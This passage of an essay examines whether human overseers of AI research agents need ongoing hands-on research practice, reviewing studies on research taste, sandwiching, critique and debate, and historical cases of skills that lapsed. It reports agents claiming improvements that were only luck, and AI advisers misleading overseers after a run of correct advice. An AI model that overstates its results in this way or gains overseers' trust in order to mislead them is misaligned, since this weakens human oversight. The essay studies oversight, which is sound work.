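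This is partly because reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict." Once they had results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely beat a simple prompt. The people doing the work also found that one AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist, and another on datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed.

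This is a strong argument for having someone carry out an idea before anyone trusts it, but that person doesn't have to be the judge. The reviewers who marked the AI ideas down had read a paper and looked at the code, but had not run the experiments themselves. An overseer whose agents can run a pilot study overnight can get the same kind of information, which running an unrelated experiment by hand each quarter would not provide. Research experience may well have helped the later reviewers make sense of the results, but Si and colleagues did not compare them with people who lacked it.

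### People and AI predicting which idea will work

AI systems may not have to be very good at judging untested ideas to beat people at it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to break its rules, and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts in the relevant topic judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up older papers, was right 64.4% of the time.

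On 45 pairs, that is 29 correct answers against 22, so the difference could easily be chance. Counting only the best-performing expert on each topic gives 60%, but this overstates the experts' accuracy because Wen and colleagues picked the best performers using their scores on the same questions. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Each expert's answer matched the majority of their group of five 75% of the time, compared with 69% if all five had guessed at random.

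The AI system needed special training to do this well. Without it, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time scored close to chance. The trained system reached 77% on a larger set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on unpublished projects that it could not have seen. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models with similar training can match or beat much larger ones. The skill therefore seems to come from studying many past results, which a model can do far faster than a person. People rarely get to predict the results of thousands of experiments and learn the answers, and doing a few experiments by hand doesn't provide that practice.

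### Taste in alignment research

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two researchers comparing the same proposals agreed about which was better 53% of the time, again close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs and were highly confident in their answers. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can fix.

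Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs with clear differences in score. They estimated that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5, the best of the models they tried, agreed 60% of the time. This gap does not necessarily show that people judge research better, because the answers are other researchers' opinions, and a model with better judgement than people would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that the people had discussed and revised their answers, while the models had no chance to do so.

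Leike may be right that most alignment research takes taste to evaluate, but these results suggest that many researchers with relevant experience differ in taste, at least when they look at a proposal alone. If an overseer approves a direction by personal judgement, an equally experienced colleague might reject it.

### Research in progress

People may be better at choosing the next step in a project already under way, since they can see what has happened so far. Anthropic examined 129 sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed several models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's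 step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

The rise is informative because all the models faced the same moments. The 64% figure is weak evidence of who has better judgement, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the comparison unequal. A fair test would include moments when the researcher chose well and the model might have chosen badly. The judge was also a Claude model, which may favour the steps that Claude models suggest. Anthropic still says that people have the advantage in research taste for now.

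*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on similar choices between two paths in long research and engineering tasks. It counts an answer as correct only if the model picks the better path whichever one it sees first, so a model that guessed each time would score about 25%. The best model scored 59.7%, well above guessing but far from reliable.

The best evidence that AI has overtaken people at part of this work is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which compared AI models with 24 experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The experts and models described experiments to the same coding agent rather than writing code themselves, then read its reports and decided what to try next, much as an overseer directs agents. Each could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. A model counted as twice as efficient as an expert if it reached in 20 hours a score that the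 expert needed all 40 to reach.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average of three experts worked on each task, so the best attempt came from a small group. The model cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

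Unlike many alignment questions, each problem came with a quick and accurate score and was set in advance, so nobody had to decide whether it was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks, its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the score visible, so a fair comparison would give the model a higher figure, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance.

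People were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at checking whether an improvement was real, an advantage that matters a lot for oversight. Randomness in training can make the same experiment score slightly better or worse each time. The strongest human researchers measured this variation at the start and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. An agent that works this way can raise a score quickly and still report some improvements that are only luck.

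### What a weak judge can add

These results give some support to the view that human taste is not worth preserving. Active researchers miss most planted errors and often can't tell which ideas will work, and a model now chooses experiments more efficiently than they do. On this view, the time a practice regime takes would be better spent running more experiments or improving AI reviewers.

However, the value of a second judge depends on whether they catch errors that the first one missed. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws and a person catches only 30% of them. If the person is just as likely to catch the flaws that the AI missed, the share that gets past both falls from 20% to 14%. If the person only catches flaws that the AI also catches, it stays at 20%. A poor reviewer who catches some of the flaws the AI misses can therefore be more useful than a good one who misses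 the same flaws as the AI.

The same is true of predictions, as long as the person does better than chance. Suppose an expert is right 60% of the time and an AI system 64.4% of the time, like the best experts and the trained system in the test by Wen and colleagues, and that their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 73% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right only 55% of the time. A laboratory choosing between ideas should still follow the AI every time, but it would know which choices were close enough to justify a pilot study. An expert who is right 49% of the time adds nothing to this, even if their errors are independent of the AI's.

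Some evidence suggests that people and AI systems make different mistakes. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites work in which AI-written reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than expert reviewers did. The difference over repeated experiments in TasteVal is another example. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that later caused incidents on its website. This estimate is good evidence that AI review adds to human review, but it doesn't show whether human review still adds much to AI review.

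The differences may also shrink because training on human approval leaves mainly the errors people overlook, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, or because overseers pick up blind spots from the agents they learn from.

Human review therefore seems worth keeping for finished work, where people catch some errors and missing one can have serious consequences. There is much less reason to rely on human taste to choose between untested ideas, because several of these studies found that people performed close to chance, and a small experiment can often show which idea is better.

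It is harder to tell whether overseers need to run experiments to stay useful as reviewers. People may learn to measure variation first from being fooled by a lucky run. Now that Jaffe and Sherburn have described this habit, a laboratory can write it into its agents' instructions, but it can't do that for good habits whose absence nobody has noticed yet. People who still run experiments may be quicker to notice what is missing, though none of these studies tested this.

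## Experiments: can AI help make up for a judge's missing skill?

Most of the people in those studies judged research without AI help, but overseers will have plenty of it, which could change what they need to know. If AI help lets someone who has never run an experiment judge research as well as a practising researcher, laboratories have little reason to have their overseers keep doing research.

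### Sandwiching

It is hard to test whether people can supervise a system that knows more than any human, because nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. In 2021 Cotra proposed a way to address this problem, called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between that of two groups of people. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the result. The researchers then improve the method and repeat the cycle, hoping to find a method that works the first time without an expert check.

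Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, replacing the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it properly. Participants got help by chatting with a language model that often made mistakes.

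| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

Help closed 55% of the gap to the experts on the exam questions and 63% on the story questions. But the participants learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers could not do.

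These averages leave out the best of the five people in each group, who scored 84% and 89% without help. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching needs participants who lack the skill. The excluded scores still matter for the question of practice, because a skilled person working alone beat the average unskilled person with help. But there was only one such person per task, and the researchers could not fully rule out cheating.

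Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that people were less likely to be right when they had longer conversations with the model. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody got better at spotting the model's errors. The advantage would disappear once the model knew everything the person did.

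In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's initial answer was right on three of the four. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but would have scored 75% by always accepting its initial answer. When that answer was wrong, only 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) ended up with the right one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

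### Critique

In critique, a model lists possible flaws in a piece of work, and a person decides which ones are real. This should be easier than finding the flaws.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether criticisms written by a model help people find flaws in summaries of short texts. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice. Reviewers without help found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Reviewers who saw eight criticisms from a model found it 45% of the time, so they still missed more than half. The help didn't make reviewers noticeably less careful about which criticisms they accepted. The summary writers judged 71% of the criticisms from reviewers with help valid, compared with 73% from those without.

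The reviewers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) had some relevant skill. They were paid contractors with a median of five years' experience programming in Python, and they spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The critic model alone caught far more planted bugs than they did. Contractors who started from the model's comments wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews were no more complete than the model's own. Their main contribution was removing the model's reports of bugs that didn't exist.

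An overseer with this kind of help mostly needs to tell real flaws from imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues blamed the contractors' poor results partly on gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular code library, but did not compare contractors with and without that knowledge. The code samples were also short, unlike the large projects that agents now produce.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) recommended the journal trials' method of planting flaws as a general way to test oversight. Researchers randomly show reviewers the original or the flawed version, with or without help. Because the researchers know which flaws they planted, this design can be used on tasks that nobody can fully judge, whereas sandwiching requires trusted experts. An audience member pointed out that reviewers might learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself.

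### Debate

Debate theory assumes that the judge can settle the small question that remains at the end. Experiments with human judges test whether people can pick the right side after reading the arguments. They usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The AI debaters could read the stories and show the judges quotations that software had confirmed as genuine.

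Two later studies used harder subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts across five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. Their debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than the earlier studies used.

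The table gives judges' accuracy without help and then with it, on questions with two possible answers:

| | One adviser | Debate | People who had read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% | About 89% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | – |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% | – |

Debate beat the single adviser each time, and in the story experiment it almost closed the gap. But those judges lacked information, not skill, since they could understand the story once a debater quoted the relevant lines. An overseer who has not read an experiment's logs is in a similar position only if they understand the experiment well enough to follow the logs.

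The newest result is much weaker. Judges in Carro and colleagues' debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only about eight points above it, so some of their gain may be a return towards chance. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

GPT-5.2, one of the weaker AI judges in the same study, got 84.9% of its answers right before seeing any debate. It may have learned the facts in training. Even so, a lab that only wanted accurate verdicts on such claims would do better asking the model than asking a non-expert who had read a debate. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy but not that of most other AI judges.

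Current results may not last as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 tests of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four games did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

### Does help benefit skilled judges too?

Even if help lifted non-experts to the level of unaided experts, practice could still be useful, because a laboratory can give experts the same help. Sandwiching does not test whether experts would still do better in that case, since only the non-experts receive help. None of the critique and debate experiments above gave expert and non-expert people the same help and compared the results.

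Two studies offer some indirect evidence. Khan and colleagues showed the same debates to several AI judges and found that the more capable judges were more accurate at every level of debater skill, so debate did not make up for a weak judge. Carro and colleagues found that human judges who started out less confident gained about four points more than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and confidence is a poor measure of skill.

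Errors in the help itself probably matter more. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which novices tended to follow bad AI advice and experts tended to reject good advice. The radiologists described earlier fit the first half of this pattern, since wrong suggestions misled the inexperienced ones most. Help could therefore shrink an expert's advantage when the AI is right but enlarge it when the AI is wrong, which is the situation oversight mainly exists for.

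In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges with mainstream views kept it 39.5% of the time and sceptics 61%, so being broadly right about the subject did not protect judges from being misled on specific claims.

Unsure judges kept more of their right answers with debate than with a single adviser. Judges who started with low confidence abandoned 41% of their right answers with a single adviser and 12% with debate. For highly confident judges, the figures were 27% and 13%. If low confidence is a rough sign of missing knowledge, hearing the other side may make up for some of what a judge doesn't know.

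Explanations have less consistent effects. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI. They corrected 27.5% of the AI's errors when it gave only its answer and 47.5% when it also explained its reasoning. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, without improving average accuracy.

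*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI advisers became more persuasive after a run of helpful advice, while human advisers did not. AI agents may therefore find it easier to mislead an overseer after they have been right for months. It is unclear whether running experiments by hand would make the overseer more sceptical.

### Research questions without a known answer

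These experiments on critique and debate all used questions with known answers or work whose flaws someone could check. Many of an overseer's decisions have no known answer and can't be checked this way, such as whether a set of experiments justifies releasing a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models with a weaker AI judge, warns that its results may not carry over to tasks where correctness is ambiguous.

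Some researchers have started to use sandwiching on more open-ended tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model as it writes a product requirements document, which has no single right answer. The document can still be judged against what the user intended, but there is no such standard for whether a research conclusion is true.

Peer review is closer to an overseer's job. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. One scientist praised the AI reviews' technical judgement but thought some points in the human reviews could come only from years of experience. On another paper, three of the AI's criticisms got the same comment: "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." Evidently, active researchers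 can sometimes judge only whether a criticism is plausible when the work is outside their speciality. A practice regime would have to keep overseers familiar with the methods their agents use, not just with research in general.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a machine learning paper after reading one AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Their closer agreement does not show better judgement, because there was no right answer to compare the ratings with. The critique may have helped them see the same real strengths and weaknesses, or all four may have relied on it too much.

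None of these studies tested whether non-experts with AI help can judge open research questions as well as experts.

### A test with experts and non-experts

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer. Researchers would choose fuzzy tasks that specialists find easy to judge and other people find hard. One might be deciding whether a test for deception supports its authors' conclusion. The specialists' verdicts would serve as the right answers. Non-specialists would then judge the same work with different kinds of AI help, and the researchers would measure how much closer each kind brought their verdicts to the specialists'.

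If specialists' verdicts serve as the answers, a mistake that the whole field makes would count as correct. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research projects that finished after the model's training data ended, because the model could not have memorised the outcome and the completed work would supply an answer. They propose another exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with help from agents.

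To settle whether overseers need practice, the experiment would have to compare researchers who still run experiments, researchers who stopped at least a year ago, and people who have never done research. All three groups should have the same AI help, and the experimenters should record how often the AI's own verdict was right. If everyone simply accepted that verdict, the groups would score the same because the overseers would be adding nothing to the AI's judgment.

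The study should also report separately on cases where the help was wrong, because an overall average can hide them. Suppose the help is wrong 5% of the time, and everyone accepts it when it is right. If practising researchers catch half of the errors and other reviewers catch a fifth, their overall accuracy is 97.5% and 96% respectively. The second group lets through 60% more errors, though its accuracy is only 1.5 percentage points lower. Detecting this difference in catch rates with 80% probability would take about 40 independent cases of wrong help per group. At a 5% error rate, that means about 800 reviews per group, so planting errors in the help would be far quicker.

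If people who had never done research judged it as well as practising researchers, including on planted errors, and both groups beat the AI's verdict alone, overseers would not need to practise research to judge it. The trial would have to be large enough to rule out a difference that matters, because a small one could miss it. If former researchers matched practising ones but people who had never done research did not, laboratories would need to give new overseers hands-on training but could let them stop afterwards. If former researchers did worse than practising ones, only random assignment could show whether stopping was the reason.

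## History: skills that lapsed without harm and skills that were missed

No laboratory has run such a trial, but history offers looser evidence, because whole professions have stopped practising skills their members once thought essential. Few engineers can still use a slide rule and few programmers write machine code, yet engineering and software have advanced a lot since those skills were common.

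The strongest argument from these cases is that practice takes time and effort every year, while the harm that older experts predicted mostly never came. People who give up lower-level work also get more practice at the level above it. An engineer who leaves the arithmetic to a machine can compare ten designs in the time that one used to take. An overseer who runs no experiments by hand might see the results of hundreds a year, and the model that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas suggests that seeing many results can improve judgement. On this view, a practice regime takes time away from a more important skill to preserve one that matters less each year.

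### Calculators in schools

Until the early 1970s, engineers did most everyday calculations with slide rules, printed tables and pencils. A slide rule gives about three digits of an answer and doesn't show where the decimal point goes, so the user has to estimate the size of the answer. In 1972 Hewlett-Packard began selling the HP-35, a pocket calculator that gave ten digits and placed the decimal point. Slide rules had nearly vanished from engineering by the end of the decade.

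Schools changed more slowly because many teachers and parents feared that children would never learn arithmetic. Their fear led researchers to measure the effect. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) compares two meta-analyses. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies and Ellington (2003) pooled 54, most of them American. The studies compared students who used calculators in class with students who didn't. The table gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, with a plus sign where calculator users did better.

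| What the studies measured | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, tested without calculators | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, tested with calculators | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

A gap of 0.14 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and −0.02 is practically no difference. So students who learned with calculators could still calculate without them.

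Hembree and Dessart found one exception, in fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where calculator users did worse by 0.15 standard deviations in seven studies. Hembree (1984) concluded in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, the dissertation behind that meta-analysis, that sustained use at this age "appears to damage students' basic skills".

These results are weaker evidence for letting a skill lapse than they seem, because the students kept practising arithmetic. Hembree's favourable finding concerns calculators used alongside traditional teaching. Most of the studies in Ellington's meta-analysis also tested students straight after the lessons. An earlier version of that work, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000), found too little data to say whether students kept their skills. The studies support adding a tool while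 practice continues, which is closer to a practice regime than to giving up practice.

A project in England gave children calculators throughout primary school, taught them mental methods explicitly, and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. Hodgen and colleagues describe a follow-up in which these children understood arithmetic better, were more fluent at it, and used calculators less often than a comparison group. Another English study found lower attainment both where children rarely had access to calculators and where they had access on most days, though schools that differ in calculator access probably differ in other ways too.

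Hodgen and colleagues favour teaching students to estimate so that they can check a calculator's answers. Someone who means to multiply 4.1 by 19 but leaves out the decimal point will get 779, and should notice that the answer ought to be near 80. Estimation is the part of arithmetic most like judging. People had to practise it whenever they used a slide rule, but calculator users have to learn it deliberately.

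### Assembly language

In the early 1950s programmers wrote almost everything in machine code, which consists of numbers that stand for very simple processor operations, or in assembly language, which gives those operations short names. In 1957 IBM released its Fortran compiler, a program that translates a more readable language into machine code. Many programmers doubted that a machine could produce code as fast as their own. Today most programmers never write assembly language, and many can't read it.

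They can safely do this because other people can test compilers thoroughly. A written standard sets out what a valid program must do, so compiler developers can run thousands of programs whose correct results they know. They can also generate random programs, translate each with several compilers and compare the results. If two compilers give different results for a program whose result the standard fixes, at least one of them is wrong, and developers can discover this without reading the machine code.

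For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers for three years and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. CompCert did best. Its developers had written a computer-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning, and in about six years of processor time the tests found no wrong code from the steps the proof covers. Programmers thus stopped reading machine code while compilers still had faults, but other people had good ways to find them.

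The people who still read machine code include compiler developers, malware analysts, and programmers who need exact control over speed or timing, as in video decoding and cryptography. They matter most where the language standard leaves out something users care about. For example, a programmer may add a line that wipes a password from memory once the program has finished with it. A compiler may delete that line because nothing reads the memory afterwards and the program's output stays the same. The standard allows this, but the password stays in memory, where a thief could find it.

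Deliberate sabotage is harder to catch. In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a backdoor to the login program and copies this behaviour into every new version of itself. A reader of the source code would find nothing wrong. David Wheeler later developed a defence, which is to translate the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler, use the result to translate the same source code again, and compare the outcome with the suspect compiler bit by bit. The check works without anyone reading machine code, as long as the second compiler doesn't contain the same backdoor and translation gives identical results every time.

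### Celestial navigation

Sailors can find their position by measuring the height of the sun or a star above the horizon with a sextant, noting the exact time and consulting tables. A skilled navigator gets within about 1.5 miles, while GPS gets within feet. The US Naval Academy taught the method for more than a century and cut the required course in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). The fleet ended its training in 2006. The Navy's announcement, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), gives 2006 as the year the Academy dropped the subject, so some lessons may have continued after the full course ended.

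The Navy began training ship navigators in celestial navigation again in 2011, and the Academy brought back lessons in 2015. Neither account mentions a ship that got into trouble because it lacked a sextant. Officers had become more worried about cyberattacks, and one of the Academy's navigation teachers told the Los Angeles Times that "there's no backup". Arneson adds that electrical faults and satellite failures are more likely than cyberattacks to cause a breakdown. The Navy wanted a backup in case it lost GPS, and the case is not evidence that officers had become worse at judging a position on a chart.

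The Naval Academy restored only three hours of teaching on celestial navigation, within a broader navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. Ocean Navigator objected that the lessons left out the core work of a celestial navigator. Nearly 600 midshipmen a year also encountered the subject on summer cruises, but most graduates would presumably need more training before they could rely on celestial navigation.

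The Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation fairly easily because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped, and one of its instructors shared materials. A volunteer group founded in the early 1980s to preserve the skill once had more than 500 navigators, but it disbanded in 2002 after the older ones died.

A sextant can also serve as a check while GPS is still working. A sextant position may be 1.5 miles out, so it can't improve on a good GPS reading, but it will expose a false signal that puts the ship 20 miles off course. An overseer's own small experiment could likewise expose a large error in the agents' work, even if it is much cruder than that work.

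### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in several American nuclear warheads. The United States stopped making it in the early 1990s and later dismantled the main plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, started a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed more Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left, as GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

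The NNSA recognised the danger from the start. It planned to open a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant while the new one was being built, and develop a substitute material. But the new plant started about a year late, and the agency moved money from the pilot plant to other programmes and did not work on the substitute until 2007. In March of that year it found problems in its final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort failed to fix them on schedule. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

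GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby. (The figure of $92 million that sometimes appears counts the substitute twice.)

Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the technical problem in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009). The old process had left an impurity in one of the ingredients, and a later step depended on it. The original makers had never documented this dependence. The new plant removed more of the impurity, which made the Fogbank worse. Once the team understood this, it added the impurity back in a controlled amount. Retired experts might not have been able to explain what was wrong, because they had made good Fogbank without knowing why it was good. Their knowledge was tacit, like that of the laser builders who used short wires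 in Collins's study.

The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency acknowledged that retirements had made it harder to restart production, but described the new material as at least as good as the old. The two accounts are consistent if the agency still had the written recipe but it was incomplete.

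Even this well-known failure doesn't show that the lapse was a mistake. The $69 million was about 2% of the W76 programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion. Continuing to make Fogbank for the roughly 14 years in between would have saved the United States money only if it had cost less than about $5 million a year, ignoring the trouble the delay caused the Navy. A working plant in the nuclear weapons complex could easily cost more than that.

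Remaking Fogbank was worth so much trouble partly because the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons. The NNSA had considered a cheaper substitute in 2000, but it could not yet confirm with computer simulations that the substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. If explosive tests had still been available, the agency might have tried the substitute. Losing a way to judge new designs made the skill of producing the old material more valuable.

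### Certifying warheads without testing them

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests after September 1992, but the laboratories that design its warheads still had to vouch for them. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) used interviews with designers to examine what would happen to their skill. Designers predicted a warhead's behaviour with computer programs, but the programs were approximations, so someone had to judge how far to trust them. Explosive tests had shown designers when their judgement was wrong. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if testing and design stopped for long enough, the designers' knowledge could die with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it.

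They supported the argument with the history of the first atomic bombs. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies but still took four years to test its first bomb.

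The knowledge has not died out so far. The government paid for powerful simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and the laboratories' directors kept reporting each year on whether the warheads were safe and reliable. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded in 2009 that refurbishment could keep the warheads going for decades with no expected loss of confidence, but worried that the programme was losing the expertise to do it. Nobody had set off a refurbished warhead, so JASON's confidence depended on the kind of expert judgement that the programme might be losing.

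Congress responded to this worry in late 2015 by creating the Stockpile Responsiveness Program. The law requires the NNSA to continually exercise all the abilities needed to conceive, design, certify and produce nuclear weapons, and to pass direct experience from one generation of designers to the next. Designers, whose main duty is to judge existing weapons, can thus practice on a new design without the country having to build it. Congress adopted the program as a precaution, and there is no public evidence on whether it makes designers better at certification. Archives and new ways of teaching weapons science, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes, are also safeguards.

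An oversight failure in another warhead programme is closer to the situation of an AI overseer. An Air Force officer was responsible for reviewing the NNSA's refurbishment of the B61 bomb. Air Force officials told GAO that he failed because he lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job. The NNSA had not completed all the tests it had agreed to, and the Air Force raised no concerns until production was about to begin. The Air Force then demanded extra tests, which were due to finish after the bombs were back in service.

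GAO recommended that such officers have the expertise and resources to review the NNSA's progress, but not that they design bombs themselves. Someone who carefully tracked the test plan could have noticed a missing test, though telling whether the test mattered takes more knowledge.

### Which lapses people remember

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember the lapses that caused trouble and forget that anyone worried about the rest. Suppose 100 skills lapse and five of the lapses do harm. If all five harmful lapses become well-known stories and only two of the harmless ones do, five of the seven stories (71%) will be about harm, although only 5% of the lapses were harmful.

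People also have reasons to retell particular stories. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* complains that others used the Fogbank trouble to argue for designing new warheads, and says the recovery showed that existing programmes were good enough. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads GAO's report as blaming poor planning and management at least as much as a shortage of trained workers. Both groups want fewer nuclear weapons, so they have a stake too, but GAO's account does support the point about management. In that account, the new plant's start slipped by almost exactly as much as the whole programme did.

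Some harm goes unnoticed, which biases the record the other way, making lapsed skills look less important than they were. If engineers who never learned to estimate choose slightly worse designs, nobody will trace this to the end of the slide rule. A loss of judgement is especially easy to miss, because the people who could have recognised the bad decisions have lost the skill to do so.

The calculator studies suffer less from this problem because researchers measured both groups of students whatever the outcome. For other skills, someone could start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every course the Naval Academy cut in the 1990s, and find out what happened in each case. Without such a list, a laboratory can't use these cases to estimate how often lapses do harm. They are more useful for working out why some lapses did harm and others didn't.

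### When a lapse is harmless

Five conditions seem to have protected people who gave up a skill:

- They could say exactly what the tool's output should be.
- The tool's errors showed up quickly.
- They could check the tool against something independent of it.
- Some specialists kept the skill.
- Other people could relearn it before they badly needed it.

Compilers come close to meeting all five, and so do calculators. Fogbank production had lost its specialists, but bad batches failed their tests and the NNSA relearned the process about a year late. Warhead certification fails the first two conditions and arguably the third. A handful of cases can't prove that these are the right conditions, though there is a plain reason why each should matter. Alignment work meets them to very different degrees:

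| | Running experiments | Writing research code | Checking proofs | Judging whether a model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact standard for the output | Rarely | For parts that tests cover | Yes, if the proof is formal | No |
| Errors show quickly | Crashes do, bad designs often don't | Crashes do, wrong numbers often don't | Yes, if the proof is formal | Perhaps only after release |
| Independent check | Repeat the experiment | Write a second version | Use a second proof checker | Mostly other people's judgement |
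| Specialists remain | For now | For now | For now | For now, but few |
| Time to relearn | Unknown | Probably short | Years for unfamiliar mathematics | Unknown |

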